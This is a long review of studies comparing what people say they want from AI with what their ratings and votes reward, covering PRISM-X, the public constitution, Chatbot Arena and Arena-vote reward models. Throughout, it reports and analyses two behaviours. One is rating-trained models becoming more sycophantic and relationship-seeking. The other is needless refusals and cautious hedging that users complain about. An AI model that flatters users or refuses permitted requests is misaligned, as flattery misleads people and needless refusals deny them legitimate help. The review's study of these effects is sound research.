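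The 75.8% may be considerably inflated. Training ran for ten rounds, and the researchers kept the results from the round that did best on the test choices. If they did this separately for each test, as they seem to have done, they were picking the best of ten scores on a test with only ten questions. Random guessing would score about 74% on the best of ten independent attempts. Successive training rounds are far from independent, so the boost from selection must be smaller than it would be for random guessing, but it could still be large. A simpler method without this selection reached about 62% using a reader's own choices.

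That is no better than the best method based on the survey, which reached 63.4% even for readers it had no choices from. This figure is also hard to interpret. The method starts from tastes that all the readers share and uses the survey to make small adjustments, so most of its success may come from those shared tastes. The study didn't test the same method without the survey, so it can't show how much the stated preferences contributed.

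Chung and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because the survey asked the wrong questions, because there were too few readers, or because people's stated tastes contradict their choices. The questions look like a serious problem, since they covered things like favourite genres, reasons for reading and the importance of a gripping plot, while the passages were random 150-word extracts. A reader who loves a good plot can't judge one from 150 words. PRISM had the same mismatch, because the attribute people described was not the one researchers could measure.

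### When the choices cost money

Only one study in this section tied people's pay to what they chose and wrote. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 more choices, which served as the right answers. The researchers then drew one decision at random and played the chosen lottery for real money. The decision could come from the participant's own choices, from an AI that had seen only the instructions, or from an AI that had seen only the first 13 choices, so participants had a financial reason to choose honestly and write clear instructions. They earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5.

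The AI with the past choices matched 74% of the new ones, and the AI with the written instructions matched 71%. That difference is statistically significant but small, at about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. It looks larger when compared with an AI that had no information about the person, which matched 65% because some lotteries are plainly better than others. Over that baseline, the instructions added 6 percentage points and the past choices added 9. With only two past choices, the AI did as well as it did with the instructions, provided those choices were difficult.

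The trouble seems to lie in the writing. Ellis and Huang had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 read each person's 13 choices and write the instructions instead. An AI following those instructions matched 73% of the new choices, about as good as having the choices themselves. So words can carry the information, but people struggled to find the right ones. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. (When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions, they did no better than the human ones, so it isn't just a matter of handing the job to an AI.)

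Instructions did worst for people whose choices were hardest to sum up in a rule. For example, someone might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances are cut to a quarter of their original size, the choice is between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Under the standard economic theory of risk, they should still prefer the smaller prize, but many people switch. Among participants who never reversed their preference this way, instructions worked about as well as choices. Among those who did so at every opportunity, choices had an advantage of about 7 percentage points. Those people would have to describe how they feel about certainty as well as risk, which few people think to do.

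The test favours past choices in one respect, since the right answers were also choices. Suppose someone writes "always take the better average payout" but then loses their nerve and takes a large certain prize instead. The test counts the instruction as wrong, but the person might prefer an AI that sticks to it because the AI wouldn't be swayed by the certain prize. Ellis and Huang note that when stated and revealed preferences differ like this, it may be unclear which is the person's true preference.

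Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Each had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them. Among people for whom one AI did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

When the models had both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Users of the two systems would therefore sometimes get different lotteries from the same evidence about what they want. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from training, because Anthropic has put more emphasis on written principles and OpenAI on human ratings, but with only two models to compare, that is a guess.

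## A model trained on people's ratings and returned to the same people

Unlike the studies above, PRISM-X, an experiment published in May 2026, trained models on people's ratings and then had the same people try them. The team, which included some of the original PRISM researchers, used the ratings that Kirk and colleagues had collected in late 2023. In September 2025 they asked the raters to try the models, and 530 of the original 1,500 took part. By then, the share of these participants who used AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used it had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

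### Four models, compared blind

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after training on everybody's PRISM ratings.
- The personalised model had similar training, but also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's own ratings.
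- The profile model had no extra training. It was a Llama model, in a small or a larger version, with a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions gave only demographic facts, such as age and education. Others added what the person had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and a summary of their past choices by another AI, GPT-4o.

The researchers trained the pooled and personalised models directly on the ratings, with the drift penalty β at 0.5, which amplifies preferences only mildly.

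Participants held four conversations: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, read replies from all four models and picked the best. They then had two minutes to chat with all four at once. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

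| Model | Picked for best first answer | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly bid, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Profile | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

People moderately preferred the models trained on ratings, even though the ratings were almost two years old. From the final rankings, the researchers estimate that the personalised model would beat the generic one 59% of the time and the pooled one 51% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from shared tastes, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a better model of people in general improved predictions more than personal information did. The pooled model may have suited the returning participants unusually well, because its training data included their own ratings.

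### What people still said they wanted

After the last conversation, participants saw the statement they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is an easy test to pass, because people like to seem consistent and few would disown a request for accurate and polite answers.

The researchers also let them edit the statement, and 46.8% did. The edits averaged 121 single-character changes, which is a lot for original PRISM statements that averaged only 40 words, or somewhere above 200 characters, though the researchers call the edits small. The average edit size probably reflects many small corrections and a few large additions. Some people only fixed their spelling, while others added rules, such as that the AI should not act as a therapist or confidant.

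The researchers had GPT-5.4 pull out the topics from participants' statements and sorted them into 20 groups. Only the "personalized guidance" group grew significantly, from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. That label probably exaggerates the demand for personalisation, because the group also covers requests for knowledgeable, helpful answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded all 1,500 original statements by hand and found requests for any kind of customisation in only 12%.

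Their hand count is also the better guide to what people asked for most. Truthfulness came first, followed by a broad category of helpfulness and kindness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%). Two human coders agreed only moderately on a sample of the statements, so small differences in this ranking mean little. But *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which counted keywords in the same statements, also ranked facts first (33.1%), followed by tone (25.5%).

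Few people asked for friendship, though some wanted "a virtual friend". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 43 people wanted the AI to seek a relationship with them and 15 wanted it not to. More people had views on whether it should seem human, with 131 in favour and 76 against.

Requests for agreement seem to have been even rarer. None of the 20 groups in PRISM-X is about agreement or praise, although groups this broad could include a few such requests. Some people asked for validation of their feelings, or for answers in line with their religious views. Far more people, 18%, objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence them.

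### What training changed

GPT-5.4 also graded the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on sycophancy and several other traits. These included relationship-seeking (acting as a social peer, for example by claiming shared experiences), specificity (giving concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes) and opinionatedness (taking clear positions).

The table's second column compares the two trained models with the two untrained ones. The third gives the change in a participant's rating associated with one more point of a trait, or 100 more characters of text, holding the table's other features constant. Multiplying the two roughly estimates how much each feature contributed to the trained models' higher ratings.

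| Feature | Change with training | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | +0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | +0.06 | 0.0 |

The products add up to about 6 points, and the trained models' average lead over the untrained ones was about 6.9. Specificity contributed the most, and it is close to what people had asked for in one of the 20 groups, which covers requests for detailed, easily understood explanations. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for a little under a third of the 6 points. On this estimate, training mostly gave people more of what they had asked for or would not mind, along with a smaller amount of sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which few had asked for.

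The estimate treats correlations as causes, but people may have rated specific or flattering answers highly for some other reason. The changes in the second column also overstate the effect of training on the generic model, because the comparison group includes the profile model, which scored lowest on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. For example, the trained models' first answers were 71 characters longer than the untrained average, but only 49 characters longer than the generic model's.

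Even after training, sycophancy was low, averaging 3.09 out of 10 in the personalised model. The AI grader was very consistent when it scored the same conversations again, but this doesn't show that a person would have called those replies sycophantic, or that the grader could tell flattery from deserved agreement.

Sycophancy also reinforced itself slightly. In conversations with the trained models, when a user's message scored one point higher for praising or agreeing with the AI, the model's reply scored 0.15 points higher for sycophancy. A more sycophantic reply in turn predicted slightly more agreement from the user. This rarely built up, because about 90% of users got the lowest possible score for praise or agreement and the chats lasted two minutes. Both this loop and the effects of relationship-seeking could differ with longer use.

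PRISM-X did not grade accuracy, so it can't show whether training on ratings made the models more or less truthful, which is what people had asked for most. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 of the original conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to estimate how often people reward errors.

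### Longer answers and the failure of profiles

Length had its clearest effect on people's first choice among four answers, before any conversation could develop. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by 1.57, which would raise a 25% chance to about 34%. The generic model's first answers averaged 306 characters, so 100 more is about a third more text. As in the original PRISM study, answers were short enough that extra text could be useful detail.

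Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. The table shows each model's odds of being picked for its first answer, relative to the generic model's.

| Model | Odds before adjusting | Odds after adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Profile | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Length accounted for almost all of the pooled model's lead on first answers. It accounted for less of the lead in later ratings, which fell from 4.33 points to 2.54 after adjusting for length.

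Short answers also explain much of the profile model's failure. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, and once the researchers adjusted for length, people were about as likely to pick it as to pick the generic model. The adjustment also reduced its deficit in the ratings from 3.61 points to 1.96, so brevity explains only part of that deficit.

The profiles themselves may have been poor. In an example the researchers print, for a retired man in his late fifties or early sixties, the "preference description" is about the value of teamwork and doesn't mention how an AI should behave. Profile models with 70 billion parameters scored about 6 points lower than those with 8 billion, but the researchers warn that they had not optimised the prompts and that the strongest commercial models would probably use a profile better. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, in which a capable model made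 good use of well-written instructions, supports that caution. PRISM-X is therefore weak evidence that written wishes are useless for personalising an AI.

Participants couldn't tell which models had information about them. When they rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences, they scored the profile model 3.9 points below the generic model, which had no information about them. They scored the pooled model, which had no information about them as individuals, 5.5 points above the generic model. Participants also picked their favourite first answer and the one that felt most personalised, and 79.4% of the time they picked the same answer for both. Some people who say they want a personalised AI may just want better answers.

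### Measures of revealed preference that disagree

In PRISM-X, different measures of revealed preference often favoured different models. Ratings and subscription bids put the same model first for the same person and type of conversation 72.3% of the time. Explicit judgements, such as ratings and bids, matched behaviour only about 30 to 39% of the time. Two random picks from four models would match 25% of the time.

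Behaviour here meant which model a person wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. Neither clearly shows approval, since someone may write more to a model because it misunderstood them, or reply first to one that asked a question. These measures are also noisy, with only about three messages per model. People wrote slightly more to the personalised model than to the generic one, by about a tenth of a message and 13 characters per conversation. They also preferred the pooled model, but did not write reliably more to it.

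Perfect agreement would be too much to expect. When participants ranked the models and then rated them, judging the same conversations on the same occasion, the model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest only 68.8% of the time. Even so, a developer who optimised for messages would be optimising for something quite different from what people say about a conversation once it is over.

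The agreement between ratings and bids is less impressive than it looks, because participants gave both straight after the chat. The researchers used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method and told participants that a high enough bid could win them a subscription, explaining only at the end that none were available. Participants may well have bid as if the money was real, but some misunderstood the rules. Bids averaged $2.96 overall and were about $0.50 lower for each test question about the price that a participant answered correctly. Adjusting for this left the differences between models unchanged, so the bids are more useful for comparing models than for setting a price.

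The researchers also tested whether an AI could predict people's rankings from what they had said about themselves. GPT-4o received each person's demographic details, description of their values and written wishes, then read that person's four conversations. It picked their favourite 40.1% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the 68.8% rate at which people agreed with themselves. Some of this success may have nothing to do with the profile, because GPT-4o, like the human participants, favoured specific, sycophantic and longer answers. The researchers did not run the test without the profile, so it is unclear how much the profile helped.

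### Which signals people are willing to give

Finally, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI on how useful and comfortable each would be and how much control it would leave the user. Methods that rely on the user's deliberate input averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods the researchers classed as passive.

| Method | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Active | 75.8 |
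| Ratings of answers | Active | 72.8 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64.0 |
| Demographics | Passive | 60.7 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 49.7 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions | Passive | 35.8 |

People liked the idea of written instructions slightly more than ratings, yet the model trained on ratings worked better for them than the one with a profile in its prompt. The comparison is imperfect because every profile contained demographic details and some contained no written wishes.

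Chat history is the most relevant passive method because commercial systems already use it to remember their users. Participants rated it about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for leaving them in control.

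## Rules the public writes for AI and votes it casts on answers

Written rules and ratings also exist on a much larger scale than in PRISM-X. About a thousand Americans helped write a constitution that Anthropic used to train a model, and visitors to a public website have cast more than a million votes on which of two answers is better. The rules and votes came from different people, so comparing them can't show whether the same people say they want one thing and reward another. It can show how differently an AI might behave if a developer relied on only the rules or only the votes.

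### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in technology, asked 1,002 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organizers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

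Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275. They treated a request that the AI report illegal activity as irrelevant because changing a constitution would not give the model a way to do that.

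A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one. To prevent this, the researchers had software sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The groups had 708 and 386 members. If everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 79% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is 0.40, well below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 and qualifies.

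The researchers worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. They chose this cut-off because they wanted to use their existing training method and thought it was more likely to work on a document of similar length.

They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The result, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), has 75 principles. Several call for truth, and others call for objectivity on every topic, clear and concise answers, and no information that the AI isn't confident about. None calls for praise or agreement, though one does call for the "most friendly" response. About half of the ideas overlap with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic's version also included an instruction, missing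 from the public's, to pick the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user".

People agreed on many of the 275 statements, half of which had a consensus score of at least 0.70. But a rule that nobody objects to often gives very little guidance. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the "most worthwhile" one. The final document omits two opening statements that did force a choice, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

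### What the public's rules changed

In constitutional AI, a model writes pairs of answers, an AI picks the one that better fits a principle, and training uses those picks as it would human ratings. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the constitutions applied only to the part of training that used potentially harmful prompts.

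| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Human raters' score for helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Human raters' score for harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

The raters' scores are Elo ratings, like those of chess players, with margins of error of about 9 points. A gap of 2 points is negligible, and a gap of 22 means one model wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the last measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, which leaves some doubt about which model the raters found safer, though they barely distinguished between the two either way.

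In other tests, however, the model trained on the public's rules relied less on stereotypes than the one trained on Anthropic's. This held in all nine social categories the researchers checked, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which only the public constitution mentions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public model seems to have declined questions of political opinion more often. Telling a model to be objective could plausibly produce both habits.

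These are impressions of the whole constitution's effect. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed any given principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not investigated this. Huang's team also left the model to resolve several conflicts between principles. For example, the public constitution asks for responses that go along with the conversation "without filter", but also for no advice on breaking the law.

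### Rankings checked against a company's rules

OpenAI already had a set of written rules, the Model Spec, and wanted to know whether the public would agree with them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because the right behaviour was debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself. Separately, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

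People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is encouraging for written rules, because ranking concrete answers is much closer to rewarding behaviour than voting on slogans is. But GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have shared the participants' taste without getting it from the Model Spec. The figure would also be easier to interpret next to the rate at which two participants agree with each other. If that rate were also about 80%, no one could expect the rules to do better.

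OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback of this kind as one influence on later versions.

### What users say in interviews

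Rules for a chatbot are only a small part of what people want from AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries in December 2025. The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Another 11.1% wanted more time for family and leisure, though this often came up only when the interviewer asked why they wanted to be more productive.

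The interviewer also asked how AI might develop in ways that went against what the person valued. People could raise several worries, and these are the ones closest to the subject of a constitution:

| Worry | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Unreliable answers, such as invented facts | 26.7% |
| Too many restrictions | 11.7% |
| Harm to wellbeing, or dependence on AI | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% |

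Unreliability was the most common worry, ahead of jobs, which fits the demand for truth in PRISM and in the public constitution. The figure for sycophancy is more significant than it looks, because people had to raise the concern themselves rather than pick it from a list. Slightly more people complained that AI is too restricted than complained about sycophancy, and their complaint matters for interpreting votes against refusals.

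The people in this study already liked Claude enough to keep using it, and Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. Interviewees also described their hopes before their worries, which may have influenced their later answers. A survey of the general public avoids some of these problems. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) showed 51,993 Americans 17 possible hopes for AI and had each person pick the three that mattered most to them. Some 48% picked curing diseases, more than picked anything else, while therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular. Someone who leaves loneliness out of their top three may still enjoy a warm chatbot without thinking that warmth is AI's main purpose.

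### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and doesn't count later votes in its ranking, according to the investment research firm Contrary Research. Voters ask their own questions, unlike most paid raters, and judge the answers by whatever standard they like. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure in their paper *Chatbot Arena*. By 2024 the site had collected more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models.

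The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It still ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. Its published code, *Arena-Rank*, gives each AI model a score based on its wins and losses, with a margin of error, whereas a reward model scores individual answers.

A high score may come from better content or from a more attractive presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, introduced a method for telling these apart. It adds the two answers' difference in style to the formula:

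P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style)

The computer fits the models' strengths and γ together from the same votes. If voters favour longer answers whichever model wrote them, γ accounts for that preference, so it no longer raises a wordy model's estimated strength.

LMSYS measured differences in proportion to the total:

difference in length = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

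LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS did the same for lists, headings and bold text, and then put all four features on a common scale.

| Features in the formula | γ for length | γ for lists | γ for headings | γ for bold text |
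|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the formula includes all four features, an answer that is one unit longer on this scale wins about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model. An answer with one more unit of lists wins less than 51% of the time. Lists seem to matter over three times as much when the formula leaves out length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more of them.

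Adjusting for style changed some models' ranks considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. Style therefore explained much of the success of some smaller models, but not the whole ranking.

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. Suppose two models answer a logic puzzle. One works through the steps and gets it right, and the other gives a short wrong answer. The voter picks the long answer because it's correct, but the formula doesn't measure correctness and may attribute part of the win to length. LMSYS gives a similar example and says randomised trials would be needed to settle how much length itself matters. It later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after newer models began to sound more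 expressive.

### Competing for the votes

A widely watched leaderboard gives companies a reason to please its voters. In April 2025, a dispute broke out over a version of Meta's Llama 4 that had ranked near the top. Meta had tuned that version for conversation but released a different one to the public, so people who chose the public model because of the ranking got a different model from the one voters had rated.

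*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which appeared the same month, describes a wider problem, which is that companies could test models privately on the site and choose which scores to report. This raises scores even without any tuning. If a company tests ten equally good versions, chance might push each measured score up or down by about 10 points. The highest score, which the company publishes, will then be about 15 points too high on average.

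The paper also found that makers of proprietary models had much better access to the site's data than makers of open ones, which made it easier for them to fit a model to what the site's voters reward. Style control can remove the advantage that longer answers get, but it can only correct for features that someone has thought to measure.

### Recovering rules from votes

Researchers have therefore tried to infer the rules that would explain people's votes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that does this with language models. A model reads pairs of answers, along with which one people preferred, and suggests a principle that would explain each choice. Software groups similar suggestions, and an AI then applies the candidate principles to the data. The principles that best reproduce people's choices make up the final list, which resembles a constitution but describes what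 people rewarded rather than what they asked for.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers instead. They convert each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features. These features are only patterns of numbers, so the researchers have GPT-5 look at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe how the answers differ. They then check the description on 300 other pairs and drop it if it doesn't fit.

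The last step estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. The researchers left out questions with a right answer, such as mathematics, so the results concern matters of taste and judgement. These were among the largest effects in the Arena votes:

| Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs where it appears |
|---|---|---|
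| Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

Each effect is the win rate of answers that have more of a feature than their rival, minus the win rate of answers that have less. An effect of −31 points therefore means that the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival about 65.5%.

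The effect of formatting looks much larger here than in LMSYS's analysis. One likely reason is that LMSYS also adjusted for how strong each model was, and Movva and colleagues did not. If the strongest models use a lot of headings and lists, some of their wins will look like a preference for that formatting. Similarly, if the models that refused most were also weaker in other ways, some of their losses will look like a dislike of refusals.

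Still, the features capture nearly everything that is predictable about these votes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they score 0.700 on the Arena data, compared with 0.716 for a reward model that people can't interpret. There is also some evidence that people know what they are responding to. In the Community Alignment dataset, where raters wrote reasons for their choices, 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one of the features that differed most between the answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. An AI judged the matches, and many of them may have been loose, but people seem to understand their own choices better here than in the email experiment by Lai and colleagues.

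Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI by taking ten rules from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 rules, 43 helped predict people's choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method tended to produce general principles, like answering with creativity and clarity, and on the Arena data it missed people's preference for formatting and their dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and they accept that counting rules isn't the only way to judge and that the two methods could complement each other.

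### How much voters dislike refusals

Refusing had the largest effect of any feature in the Arena data. By the formula in the first section, training on a preference of 65.5 to 34.5 with β at 0.1 would reduce the odds of a refusal about 600-fold, if nothing else differed between the answers.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and gave it a safety test on which guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, which means that it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. They then reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusing answer counted as the winner, and trained the model again. Changing this fairly small number of votes raised its safety score to 46.2%, and it did about as well as before on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions.

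When the researchers reversed those votes and recalculated the leaderboard, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and a version of Llama 4 dropped five places.

People don't punish refusals everywhere. In HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers rated, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which researchers built for safety training, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34 points. A developer who mixed these datasets with Arena votes would give the model conflicting signals about whether to refuse. Much of the difference probably comes from the raters' task, since Arena voters have usually requested the forbidden content themselves, while crowdworkers judging answers for a safety project have no personal interest in it.

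### Following one vote through

An example from Movva and colleagues shows how hard it is to say that voters are breaking the public's rules. A user asked for a fictional interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, whose companions had "mysteriously" disappeared. The prompt strongly implied that she ate them. One model wrote the interview as a dark comedy. The other refused, citing discomfort with content that implied harmful acts. The voter chose the interview, and Movva and colleagues list that choice as unsafe.

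Here is how some of the principles in the public constitution would apply:

| Principle: choose the response that is or does this | Answer it seems to favour |
|---|---|
| "least harmful" | Refusal, if a story like this can do harm |
| "least condones violent behavior" | Refusal, though the story needn't condone anything |
| "least scary" | Refusal |
| "as helpful to the user as possible" | Interview |
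| "most creative" | Interview |
| "least likely to judge and condemn users" | Interview |
| goes along with the conversation "without filter" | Interview |

I would choose the interview, because it is obviously fiction and nobody learns how to do anything dangerous from it. But the constitution doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't define harm or specify how much harm outweighs creativity. A voter who supported all seven principles could pick either answer in good faith. The case for refusing is stronger in another printed example, where the user wanted a detailed description of an underage character's body.

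The dislike of caution may be a better candidate for a real conflict. If someone asks whether to leave a steady job and open a café, an AI could say yes, because people regret the chances they didn't take. Or it could say that the decision depends on the person's savings and the local competition, and that it can't predict how the café would do. The public constitution clearly favours the second answer. Its principles call for responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer, admit to not having definite answers, and don't give information without high confidence in it. But answers with cautious framing win only about 40% of the time on Arena.

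Even this conflict might be partly illusory, because the "cautious" feature covers disclaimers and hypotheticals as well as honest doubt, and voters may be penalizing only the first two. In PRISM, people scored answers that asserted definite opinions 8 points lower, and answers that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic 14 points lower. They seem to have wanted answers that engaged with the question without claiming certainty. If Arena voters want the same, the public constitution describes their preferences correctly, and the recovered rule is too crude to show it.

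### Whether the two signals really disagree

A rough cross-section of American adults wrote the public constitution, whereas anyone can vote on Arena, and voters choose the prompts as well as the winners. Someone who wants erotic fiction can ask for it and then vote for the model that wrote it, while people who would object never see the exchange. The votes are therefore good evidence of what people reward when they set the task, but we can't infer much from them about what the public thinks an AI should do.

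The two groups also answered different questions. People writing rules have to think about everyone who might use the AI, including children and criminals, while people voting on answers are thinking about their own requests and know they mean no harm. Someone can consistently want AI to refuse strangers who ask how to pick a lock and be annoyed when it refuses their own request.

In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% of people voiced that annoyance without prompting, complaining that AI was too restricted. When those people vote against a needless refusal, they are rewarding what they say they want, so their votes are not evidence of a gap.

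Needless refusals can't explain all the votes. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They judged that the refusals were mostly correct and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer anyway. The preference for sexual content also remained after they removed every pair in which either answer openly refused. Some voters evidently want the content itself and aren't just objecting to being lectured. Whether that is unsafe depends on the content, since a love scene between adults is very different from instructions for a crime.

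OpenAI's exercise supports a narrower version of the conflict. Its participants came from a recruited panel and didn't write the prompts, yet their rankings also departed from the written rules on sexual and graphic content, while agreeing with them closely on honesty. The disagreement appeared over the same kind of content in two very different groups, so the peculiarities of Arena's voters are unlikely to explain all of it. But OpenAI notes that participants judged each answer in isolation. They could rank an erotic story highly without considering how a model that writes such stories would keep them from children, and some might have ranked it lower if asked to write the rule.

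## Experiments on flattery and agreement

Arena voters compare answers that differ in many ways at once, so their votes can't show how much agreement matters by itself. In an experiment, researchers can vary how much an AI sides with the user and then measure what people think of it.

### What people say about flattery

No good survey seems to have asked people directly whether they prefer honesty or flattery from an AI. The closest is the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a survey of just over 2,000 people in several countries. Among respondents, 77.4% agreed that AI should offer other viewpoints or corrections when a user discusses something inaccurate, while 37% named validation and understanding as a main benefit of using AI.

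Someone can want an AI to understand why they are upset and also to tell them when they have the facts wrong, so these answers don't necessarily conflict, although CIP treats them as in tension. The question about corrections was also easy to agree with, because it assumed the user was mistaken and mentioned no drawback. And the two figures may come from different people, since CIP divided its participants between two questionnaires.

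For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People rated validation, understanding and care as much less important from an AI than from a friend or relative, but they rated practical advice and new perspectives as about equally important from both. At least when asked in advance, people seem to want advice from an AI more than emotional support.

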